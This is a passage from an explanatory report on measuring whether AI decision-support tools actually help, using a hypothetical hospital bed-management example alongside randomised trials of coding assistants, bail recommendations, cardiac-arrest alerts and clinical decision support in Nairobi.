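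| What the assistant shows | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Net bed-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every suggestion | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 |
| Only those that match the manager's choice | 70 | 70 | 100% | 0 |
| Only those that differ from it | 30 | 10 | 33% | 15 |

The version with a perfect acceptance rate is useless, while the version whose advice managers usually reject helps as much as the original, with 70 fewer interruptions.

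The formula has two complications in practice. A manager who rejects the suggested bed may look again and find a third bed better than both the suggestion and their own first choice, so a rejected suggestion can also change a decision. If the software saves the manager ten minutes of searching, the benefit may go to a different patient whom the manager now has time to help. A calculation that considers one decision at a time leaves out that benefit.

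D(0) is harder to measure because it can't be observed once the manager has seen the suggestion. Asking managers to write down their choice first would reveal it, but would also slow them down and might make them reluctant to change their minds. Wang and Baiocchi describe another method, which is to run the assistant in silent mode for a random subset of patients, recording its suggestions without showing them. If managers pick the suggested bed for 70 per cent of patients when they can't see the suggestion and 80 per cent when they can, and the difference isn't due to chance, the suggestions changed at least 10 per cent of decisions. The true share could be higher, because some managers may have moved away from a suggested bed after seeing it. The rise of 5.6 percentage points in the Dane County bail trial is the same kind of difference.

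### What makes operators accept advice

Acceptance carries some information about the quality of advice. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 24 doctors and nurses to run a simulated labour ward as its "resource nurse", who assigns patients to rooms and nurses to patients, much as a bed manager does. Each participant played four ten-minute sessions, two with advice from a small robot and two with advice from a computer. Each adviser gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants which sessions had the good advice.

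The good advice came from a model trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven resource nurses. For the bad advice, the researchers offered the option the model rated lowest. Some of these suggestions were impossible, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room. Others were possible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage just after an operation.

Participants accepted 364 of the 411 good suggestions (89 per cent) and 47 of the 418 bad ones (11 per cent), so they could clearly tell the two apart. But the bad suggestions were about as bad as the model could make them, and a real bed manager is more likely to get one that looks reasonable but is slightly wrong.

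The 89 per cent is also weak evidence that the good advice helped. The model imitated resource nurses, so it would often have suggested what an experienced participant was about to do anyway. Gombolay and colleagues measured acceptance and trust but did not compare how the simulated patients fared with and without advice. They caution that a high acceptance rate does not imply good advice, and had obstetric staff review the model separately.

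Recent experience affected acceptance as well. Participants accepted 4 of the computer's 60 bad suggestions when the previous session's advice had also been bad, and 9 of 51 when it had been good. In the session after that, they accepted 3 of 55. The counts are small, but they suggest that an acceptance rate partly reflects what the operator has come to expect. If a hospital's data feed breaks, managers may keep accepting bad suggestions for a while because earlier ones were good.

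*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment from MUFASA, a European air traffic project, that tested how far acceptance of advice depends on whether it resembles the operator's own habits. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland worked through short simulated traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained a pair of aircraft on course to come too close, and the researchers recorded how each controller solved the conflict. Two weeks later, the controllers met the same conflicts again, but the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise the scenarios. This time the screen displayed an "automation advisory", although no algorithm had produced it. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one.

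Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent. They accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also responded about a second faster to their own.

A replay of the controller's own solution is the advice least likely to change a decision. If the controller would have solved the conflict the same way again, the advisory could not have made the traffic safer. Yet controllers accepted these advisories more often than their colleagues' solutions, which offered an alternative. A supplier could therefore raise acceptance by making its software imitate each manager more closely, even though the software would then change fewer decisions. Westin similarly warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform.

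Acceptance also depended on how busy the controllers were. They accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. At Millbrook, a rise in acceptance during a winter surge might mean only that managers had less time to consider alternatives.

The software's design also affects acceptance rates. In some of the MUFASA runs, an advisory took effect only if the controller accepted it. In others, it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. Under the 15-second rule, advice would be logged as accepted even if the controller never looked at the screen.

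Surprisingly, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the page for a follow-up project, suggests that they might be inconsistent from one day to the next, or might dislike advice from any source. Westin reports tests of both ideas. Five controllers who believed that some advice came from a person and some from a machine slightly favoured the person in questionnaires, but did not accept the person's advice more often. An analysis of repeated conflicts found that controllers were consistent in their broad approach, such as whether to steer one aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not in details such as whether to turn it left or right, and by how much.

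That inconsistency makes changed decisions harder to count. Even without an assistant, a bed manager may choose bed 12 today and bed 15 for a similar patient next week. An evaluator who compares today's choice with the manager's past choices will mistake some of this ordinary variation for the assistant's effect. Hiding suggestions at random avoids the mistake, because the variation is the same whether or not the manager sees the suggestion.

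### Are overrides mistakes?

Companies often let managers override software because a manager may know something that the software doesn't. An experiment can test whether the overrides help. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car parts retailer, where software flagged products for removal from stores and merchants could overrule it. For each product, the experiment randomised which stores allowed the merchant's discretion, so it could compare the same product with and without it.

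Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. However, the merchants beat the software on products whose sales were still growing, but did worse on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may have heard what garages are asking for.

An override rate counts these two kinds of decision together. If the retailer had banned overrides, it would have gained on old products and lost on new ones. Similarly, the log records the same click whether a bed manager overrides a suggestion because a ward has just phoned to say that two nurses are ill or because the manager has always sent such patients to another ward.

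Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm told the workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. They departed from its instructions for only 5.8 per cent of packages, a very good result by the usual usage measures, but those departures slowed packing.

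Sun and colleagues argue that some workers departed from the instructions because they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, while others were unable or unwilling to carry out a complicated instruction exactly. The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

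Acceptance and performance improved together here. Workers were not following better advice; the new algorithm was predicting what they would do anyway. This presumably saved them the time of starting with one box and changing to another. Alibaba knew this was an improvement because it also measured packing time. The overall rate of 5.8 per cent would have been a poor guide to where the problem lay, since the rate for the targeted packages was nearly 30 per cent.

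### Users' own estimates of the benefit

A hospital could also ask its managers how much time the assistant saves them. Software development provides a direct test of such answers, because programmers, like bed managers, can accept or reject what an AI tool proposes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they regularly contributed to. After a developer defined a task, METR randomly determined whether the developer could use AI on it.

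Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

These experts were judging their own work, and they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. One likely reason is that they, too, had to imagine how long each task would have taken without AI. A bed manager who says the software saves half an hour per shift is making the same kind of estimate.

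METR's trial does not show that AI slows developers down in general. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on a single complex task. It estimated that AI made them about 21 per cent faster, although the confidence interval was wide. Both trials are now old, given how quickly these tools change. An impression of being a fifth faster would have been about right for the average engineer in the Google trial but badly wrong for the developers in METR's, so the impression alone could not show whether AI was helping.

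METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents that can carry out long programming tasks. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

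METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they brought. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate also put people off. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

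Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5 per cent on six of them and by 50 per cent on the other four. The average saving is 23 per cent. If the developer keeps the four best tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5 per cent, even if the remaining tasks are randomised correctly.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This reasoning depends on developers holding back the tasks on which AI really would save the most time. Developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit of AI, which gives some reason to doubt that they can identify those tasks. But people can be wrong about the average saving and still know which of their tasks suit AI, so METR's interpretation is reasonable.

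Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some produced work of different quality in the two conditions, or chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them, so a saving in time did not necessarily equal a gain in value.

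Refusing to work without the assistant is also a usage measure, and an unusually strong one. It is good evidence that people like the tool and expect it to help them, but weaker evidence that it does, because the developers in the first trial also expected it to help and took longer. Such refusals mean a hospital would find it easiest to compare work with and without an assistant before its managers come to depend on it. The hospital should also include every eligible shift in the comparison and not let managers choose the shifts.

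Survey respondents still report large gains from AI. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites a survey in which 132 engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a 50 per cent productivity boost. A blog post, VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, shows a METR chart in which technical workers say AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so these figures may be closer to the truth than the earlier estimates, but only a measured comparison could show how close.

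The O'Reilly article concludes that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible. METR is less pessimistic and is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that researchers set in advance, and designs in which each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it. It also hopes to learn something useful from careful survey questions combined with studies of how people spend their time. Bed managers don't pick their own patients, so Millbrook would avoid the worst of the task selection that METR faced. If participation were voluntary, it could still lose the managers who liked the software most.

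Self-reports remain useful for things that managers can observe directly, such as whether the screen is confusing, whether suggestions arrive too late, and whether the software keeps proposing a ward that has closed. To report these problems, managers don't have to imagine how a shift would have gone without the software.

### Acceptance as an early signal and as a target

The acceptance rate is worth watching in the first weeks because it is easy to collect, available immediately, and can reveal a fault long before waiting times do. Suppose managers normally accept 89 per cent of suggestions, the rate for good advice on the simulated labour ward, and a broken data feed turns one suggestion in ten into bad advice, which they accept 11 per cent of the time. The acceptance rate falls to about 81 per cent. Over 100 suggestions, random variation would usually move the rate by no more than six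 points up or down, so Millbrook would have a fair chance of noticing the fault within a week.

Acceptance also helps to locate the problem when waits have not changed. The acceptance rate among suggestions that differ from the manager's choice is much more informative here than the overall rate. If it is close to zero, the hospital should look at the advice and how the software presents it. If it is high, the problem may lie in what happens after the manager accepts a suggestion.

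A rising rate is harder to interpret than a falling one. The advice may have improved, the managers may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it.

Usage and acceptance rates become still less informative once people are rewarded for raising them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A manager under pressure can click "accept" and then move the patient elsewhere. A supplier can hide the suggestions that managers are likely to reject, which at Millbrook would produce the version with perfect acceptance and no benefit. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it.

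A more detailed case comes from leaked documents about Amazon's warehouses, though the company disputes the account. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, Amazon has been testing software that recommends where warehouse staff should work. Some managers repeatedly ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the automation off. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that they complained the software missed what was happening on the warehouse floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers feared being left with too few people in their own areas.

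The leaked documents describe a plan to track overrides more closely and then enforce the software's recommendations. One goal was to reduce manual interventions. The documents also acknowledge that some sites had kept more staff than the software recommended, altered time records to hide hours, and exploited loopholes. An Amazon spokesperson said the report's central premise was wrong, the company was testing the software at a small number of US sites, and managers still made the final decision. Amazon also said some of the material came from an early planning document and did not reflect how the system works now.

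Hidden hours make the override rate look lower than it is and distort the staffing records the company would use to calculate any savings. Amazon reportedly expects to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but calls that figure theoretical because testing continues.

According to one of the leaked documents, Amazon cannot truly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforces the recommendations. This is partly right, because when managers override a recommendation, nobody finds out what would have happened had they followed it. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, it never learns what its managers would have achieved by deciding for themselves, and the acceptance rate is uninformative because it is always 100 per cent. The car-parts retailer handled this better by removing its merchants' discretion in some randomly chosen cases and keeping it in others. That is acceptable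 when the worst outcome is unsold parts. A hospital could not safely forbid a manager to reject a suggested bed, but it could randomise whether the manager sees the suggestion and leave the manager free to decide in both groups.

Millbrook could keep the acceptance rate useful as a diagnostic by leaving it out of managers' appraisals and the supplier's contract. When managers override a suggestion, the screen could ask for a brief reason, such as "ward short of staff" or "patient needs isolation". Someone should also review a sample of both accepted and rejected suggestions, because the three that lost bed-hours in the example had all been accepted, and a review of overrides alone would miss them.

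## How can a randomised trial compare work with and without the assistant?

A randomised trial avoids selection bias, but the evaluator must first decide what "without the assistant" means. At Millbrook, the alternative could be an unaided bed manager, the assistant choosing beds by itself, or a manager with a simpler tool, such as a dashboard that lists which beds are clean and staffed.

### Choosing the comparator

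The trial should compare the assistant with unaided managers if the hospital would otherwise carry on as it does now. If the hospital would otherwise buy a dashboard, the trial should include a group of managers who use one. Suppose emergency patients wait 6 hours on average under unaided managers, 5.2 hours when managers have the dashboard, and 5 hours when they have the assistant. A trial that compared the assistant only with unaided managers would find that it saved an hour, although managers could have saved 48 minutes of that just by seeing the beds on one screen.

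A trial that compares clinicians using an AI tool with clinicians who have no automated reminders could attribute to AI what a few decision trees would have delivered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added rule-based reminders to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, though the reminders were not the only cause, because the clinics were making other improvements at the same time.

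Comparing the assisted operator with the assistant alone tests whether the person improves on the software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

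Two tasks from one of those experiments show how both results can hold. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with AI, while the same kind of AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If we compare the results only with those of unaided people, the AI looks more useful for the hotel reviews (a gain of 14 points) than for the birds (9 points), yet people working with the AI did better than the AI alone only on the birds.

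Most of these experiments predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for newer studies of generative AI and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination again performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results varied greatly between experiments, and the pooled measures ranged from speed to creative quality, so neither average predicts what would happen to waits at Millbrook.

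A hospital that must keep a person in charge, for legal or safety reasons, can't replace its managers with the assistant, even if the assistant would do better alone. Finding this out would still help the hospital, because it would suggest that managers are rejecting good advice.

The unaided group also needs its usual sources of information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out a theoretical model in which the value of advice depends on what the operator already knows:

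value added by the AI's information = value of both sources together − value of the operator's own information

benefit of assistance = value added − loss from using the advice badly

Operators can misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. A bed manager may hear by phone that a ward is short of nurses, then see the assistant rank that ward low because of the same staffing figures. If the manager treats these as two independent warnings, the ward may get fewer patients than it could safely take. In the model, when the two sources overlap moderately, a weak assistant makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. A trial that kept managers away from their phones would reduce the overlap and probably make the assistant look more useful than it is on a normal shift.

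Another alternative is to use the same AI differently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared showing people AI advice with having the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting deepfakes. They simulated the second procedure by pairing the recorded judgements of people who had not seen the AI's advice.

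Independent judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, people who saw its advice changed their minds only 34 per cent of the time, while the second person chose the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. Because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, the procedure gained more accuracy than it lost.

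Between 22 and 49 per cent of cases in the comparison needed a second person. Millbrook has one bed manager on duty, and there is rarely a single correct choice of bed. The result is a good reason to test how an assistant gives its advice, but the hospital would have to count the second manager's time against any gain.

### Randomising decisions, managers, shifts or hospitals

Having chosen a comparator, the evaluator needs to decide what the coin flip assigns.

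| Chance assigns the assistant to | What the trial estimates well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | The effect of showing one suggestion | Misses benefits that go to other patients |
| Managers | The effect of having the assistant all the time | A few managers may differ greatly by luck |
| Shifts | The effect on a whole shift's patients | One shift passes its queue to the next |
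| Hospitals | The effect of full adoption | Few hospitals, each with its own circumstances |

Randomising decisions gives the most units. Each manager works both with and without suggestions, so differences in skill cancel out, as they did when METR randomised its developers' tasks. But if time saved on one patient helps a later patient in the comparison group, the trial will underestimate the assistant's value. Managers might also apply what they learn from the suggestions when they work without them.

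Randomising managers lets each one build habits for working with or without the assistant, but it leaves few units to compare. If Millbrook has eight bed managers and puts four in each group, one exceptional manager could account for the whole result.

Randomising shifts suits bed management better. The assistant can help with the whole list of patients, including by saving the manager time, and each manager can work shifts with and without it. The trial should randomly assign the assistant to one shift in each pair of similar shifts, such as two Monday nights, so that one group doesn't get more of the busy ones. The shared queue is still a problem, because a manager with the assistant may leave an easier shift for a colleague without it.

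Randomising whole hospitals keeps most of these effects inside one group. It also measures what a health service needs to know when it decides whether to buy the tool everywhere. But a trial with four hospitals has only four randomised units, even if those hospitals treat many thousands of patients.

### The stepped-wedge rollout

A health service that has already bought an assistant may be unwilling to withhold it from half its hospitals. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the assistant and ends with it, and the hospitals switch in random order. The made-up example below shows average waits at four hospitals. Waits fall by half an hour each month as winter ends, and the assistant cuts them by one hour.

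| Hospital | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 off | 6.5 on | 6.0 on | 5.5 on | 5.0 on |
| B | 8.0 off | 7.5 off | 6.0 on | 5.5 on | 5.0 on |
| C | 8.0 off | 7.5 off | 7.0 off | 5.5 on | 5.0 on |
| D | 8.0 off | 7.5 off | 7.0 off | 6.5 off | 5.0 on |

The ten "off" entries average 7.5 hours and the ten "on" entries average 5.5, but only one hour of that two-hour difference is due to the assistant. The other hour is due to the end of winter, because hospitals have the assistant mostly in the later months. Comparing hospitals with and without the assistant in the same month gives the correct answer of one hour in months 2, 3 and 4. Real hospitals also differ from one another, so analysts use a statistical model that accounts for both the month and the hospital.

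That model can still give a wrong estimate. If winter pressure eases sooner at hospital A than at hospital D, part of the difference between them will look like an effect of the assistant. The effect may also change with practice, and in month 5 hospital A is in its fourth month with the assistant while hospital D is in its first. From month 5 onwards every hospital has the assistant, so the trial has no direct comparison with unaided work. A design that keeps some hospitals unaided to the end is easier to interpret, if the service will accept it.

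### What clustering costs

A thousand decisions by 20 managers contain less information than a thousand decisions by a thousand managers. Patients who share a manager tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient of the same manager adds less new information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), the correlation between two outcomes from the same group.

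Let σ² be the variance of one outcome, and suppose each manager makes m decisions. The variance of the sum of those m outcomes is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first term is the variance of the outcomes taken separately. The second arises because each outcome is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the manager's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the outcomes were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/m. The bracket is therefore the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, known as the design effect. For 20 managers making 50 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.05, it is

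1 + (49 × 0.05) = 3.45

Dividing 1,000 decisions by 3.45 gives 290, so the trial provides about as much information as 290 independent decisions. Ignoring the clustering would make the confidence intervals only a little over half as wide as they should be, and could easily lead evaluators to find an effect where there was none.

| Managers | Decisions each | Total decisions | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions |
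|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |

Doubling the number of managers doubles the information, but doubling the decisions per manager adds only 16 per cent. Twenty managers could never provide more information than 400 independent decisions (20 ÷ 0.05), however long the trial ran. These figures assume that each manager stays in one group. If every manager works both with and without the assistant, much of the difference between managers cancels out and less information is lost.

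Shifts are clusters too. With independent patients, Millbrook would need about 1,100 patients per group to detect a difference of 1.5 hours in time spent in the emergency department. If it randomised shifts of 20 patients each, and the correlation within a shift were 0.05, it would need 1.95 times as many patients (the design effect). That is about 107 shifts per group, or three and a half months at two shifts a day. But Millbrook set 30 minutes as the smallest improvement worth paying for. Detecting a difference a third as large would require nine times as many shifts and take one hospital more than two and a half years, so several hospitals would have to run the trial together.

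### When the decision hides the outcome

Some decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a doctor keeps a patient in hospital overnight, nobody learns whether the patient would have been safe at home. In the Dane County bail trial, a judge could release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail, and researchers could observe how the person behaved after a signature release only if the judge granted one. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out what a trial can still establish despite this problem.

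The algorithm produces a recommendation for every case, including those randomly assigned to have it hidden from the judge. The arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw it, so it should affect that person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The researchers define errors by what the person would do if released on a signature. A decision is too lenient if the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and too harsh if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it.

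The court records show every lenient error but can't show harsh ones. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the change in harsh errors without counting them. The figures in this table are made up.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved well | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, behaved badly (too lenient) | 140 | 130 | −10 |
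| Cash bail, would have behaved well (too harsh) | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved badly | unknown | unknown | +10 |

Because chance formed the groups, both contain the same share of people who would behave well if released, apart from random variation. If the judge with the recommendation released 30 more of those people, 30 fewer of them must have faced cash bail. Harsh errors therefore fell by 30 and lenient errors by 10, a total improvement of 40 per 1,000 cases. In general,

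change in total errors = change in lenient errors − change in people correctly released

An evaluator who thinks needless bail is half as bad as a wrongful release can multiply the second term by 0.5.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never made the decision. In the 943 trial cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge and the algorithm disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the outcome showed which of them was right. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the algorithm recommended release, so nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had released the person. Assuming that the algorithm was right in all 89 cases, and then that the judge was, gives the lowest and highest possible difference in errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range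 with data from the other half of the trial and the details of each case.

In the interim data, covering 1,891 first arrests, the recommendation had no clear effect on the judge's errors, but the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. For new violent crime, the judge alone was preferable to the algorithm alone even if unnecessary bail counted only 0.35 times as much as a release that ended in violence. For missed court dates, the judge's advantage was clear only if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The comparison on missed dates is therefore uncertain at equal weights, although the paper's introduction describes the algorithm's error rate as significantly higher.

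The same data can test algorithms that were not part of the trial. The researchers gave details of each case to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence about current models, but a court could test a newer one on the same cases before showing its advice to any judge.

The method works better for a two-way choice, such as whether to discharge a patient today or wait, than for a choice among 20 beds. It also assumes that the recommendation in one case doesn't affect another, which is one reason the researchers used only first arrests. It defines a correct decision by what would happen after release, ignoring whether bail would have changed the outcome. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) extend the method to separate people for whom bail would prevent a crime from those who would reoffend either way. Since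 nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, this requires stronger assumptions, including that the researchers know everything that influenced the judge. They consider that last assumption plausible in their Utah trial, where judges decided from files that the researchers could also read.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* randomised individual emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers saw the model's alerts for one group of calls, while the model ran without showing them for the other.

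| Calls | Comparison | Arrests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,110 arrests in calls the model processed | Model | 85.0% |
| | Dispatchers | 77.5% |
| 654 arrests in the randomised calls | Dispatchers with alerts | 93.1% |
| | Dispatchers without alerts | 90.5% |

The model recognised cardiac arrests at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts raised their own rate by only 2.6 points. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, with or without the alerts.

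The two pairs of percentages come from different sets of calls. Only calls that the model had flagged could enter the trial, and dispatchers already recognised most of those arrests without help. Even if they had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen only from 90.5 to 100 per cent. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, slightly more than the maximum possible. Dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests with alerts and 32 of 336 without. A rough calculation from these published counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of about −2 to +7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the alerts fell well short of the maximum possible gain, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

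They also had reason to distrust the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests but sent a full emergency response to another 1,519 calls, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The main analysis dropped false alarms after randomisation and counted only confirmed arrests, so it did not account for these extra responses. It also left out calls that came in while the system was down. The model processed only 75 per cent of emergency calls during the trial, and a service deciding whether to buy it would need to include the other 25 per cent.

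Dispatchers saw alerts on some calls and not on others, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests unaided. The trial would then have understated the benefit.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health's trials avoided most of that problem by randomising clinicians instead of patients. Its AI Consult tool checks the electronic record as a clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but doesn't have to change their decision. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

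In early 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, analysed 39,849 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

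Penda also ran the tool in silent mode for the comparison clinicians, so it could count how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. During the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved than clinicians who couldn't. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues, and the number of unresolved warnings fell substantially. The study measured the tool together with a campaign to get clinicians to use it, so a clinic that installs only the software should not expect the same results.

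The doctors judged quality from written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the fall in errors may reflect better records rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for an independent trial that measures patient outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the clinician was in.

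Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted figure favours working with it, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of those in the comparison group, while another supplied 2 and 13 per cent. If some clinics have sicker patients, an imbalance like that can reverse a small difference. The adjusted figure is more credible, but a result that depends so much on adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

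The trial was also too small to detect the size of effect that was likely. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which means 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones. With about 90 patients per clinician, that implies a correlation of only 0.006 between the outcomes of patients seen by the same clinician. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, although preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would be useful when the outcome affects only 20.

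As in the earlier study, the notes improved when clinicians had AI Consult, with the panel more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives that result in its headline and reports below it that there was no significant difference for patients. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered about 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of those cases and partly in 57 per cent. Unlike in the 2025 study, they had no extra incentives to use the tool, so better uptake might have produced a larger effect.

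Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes than treatment failure, but only 31 patients in the main analysis had either. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Bed management is easier to study in this respect because the hospital can measure a waiting time for every emergency patient who needs a ward bed, whereas treatment failed for only about one Penda patient in 50.

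## What if helping one case takes resources from another?

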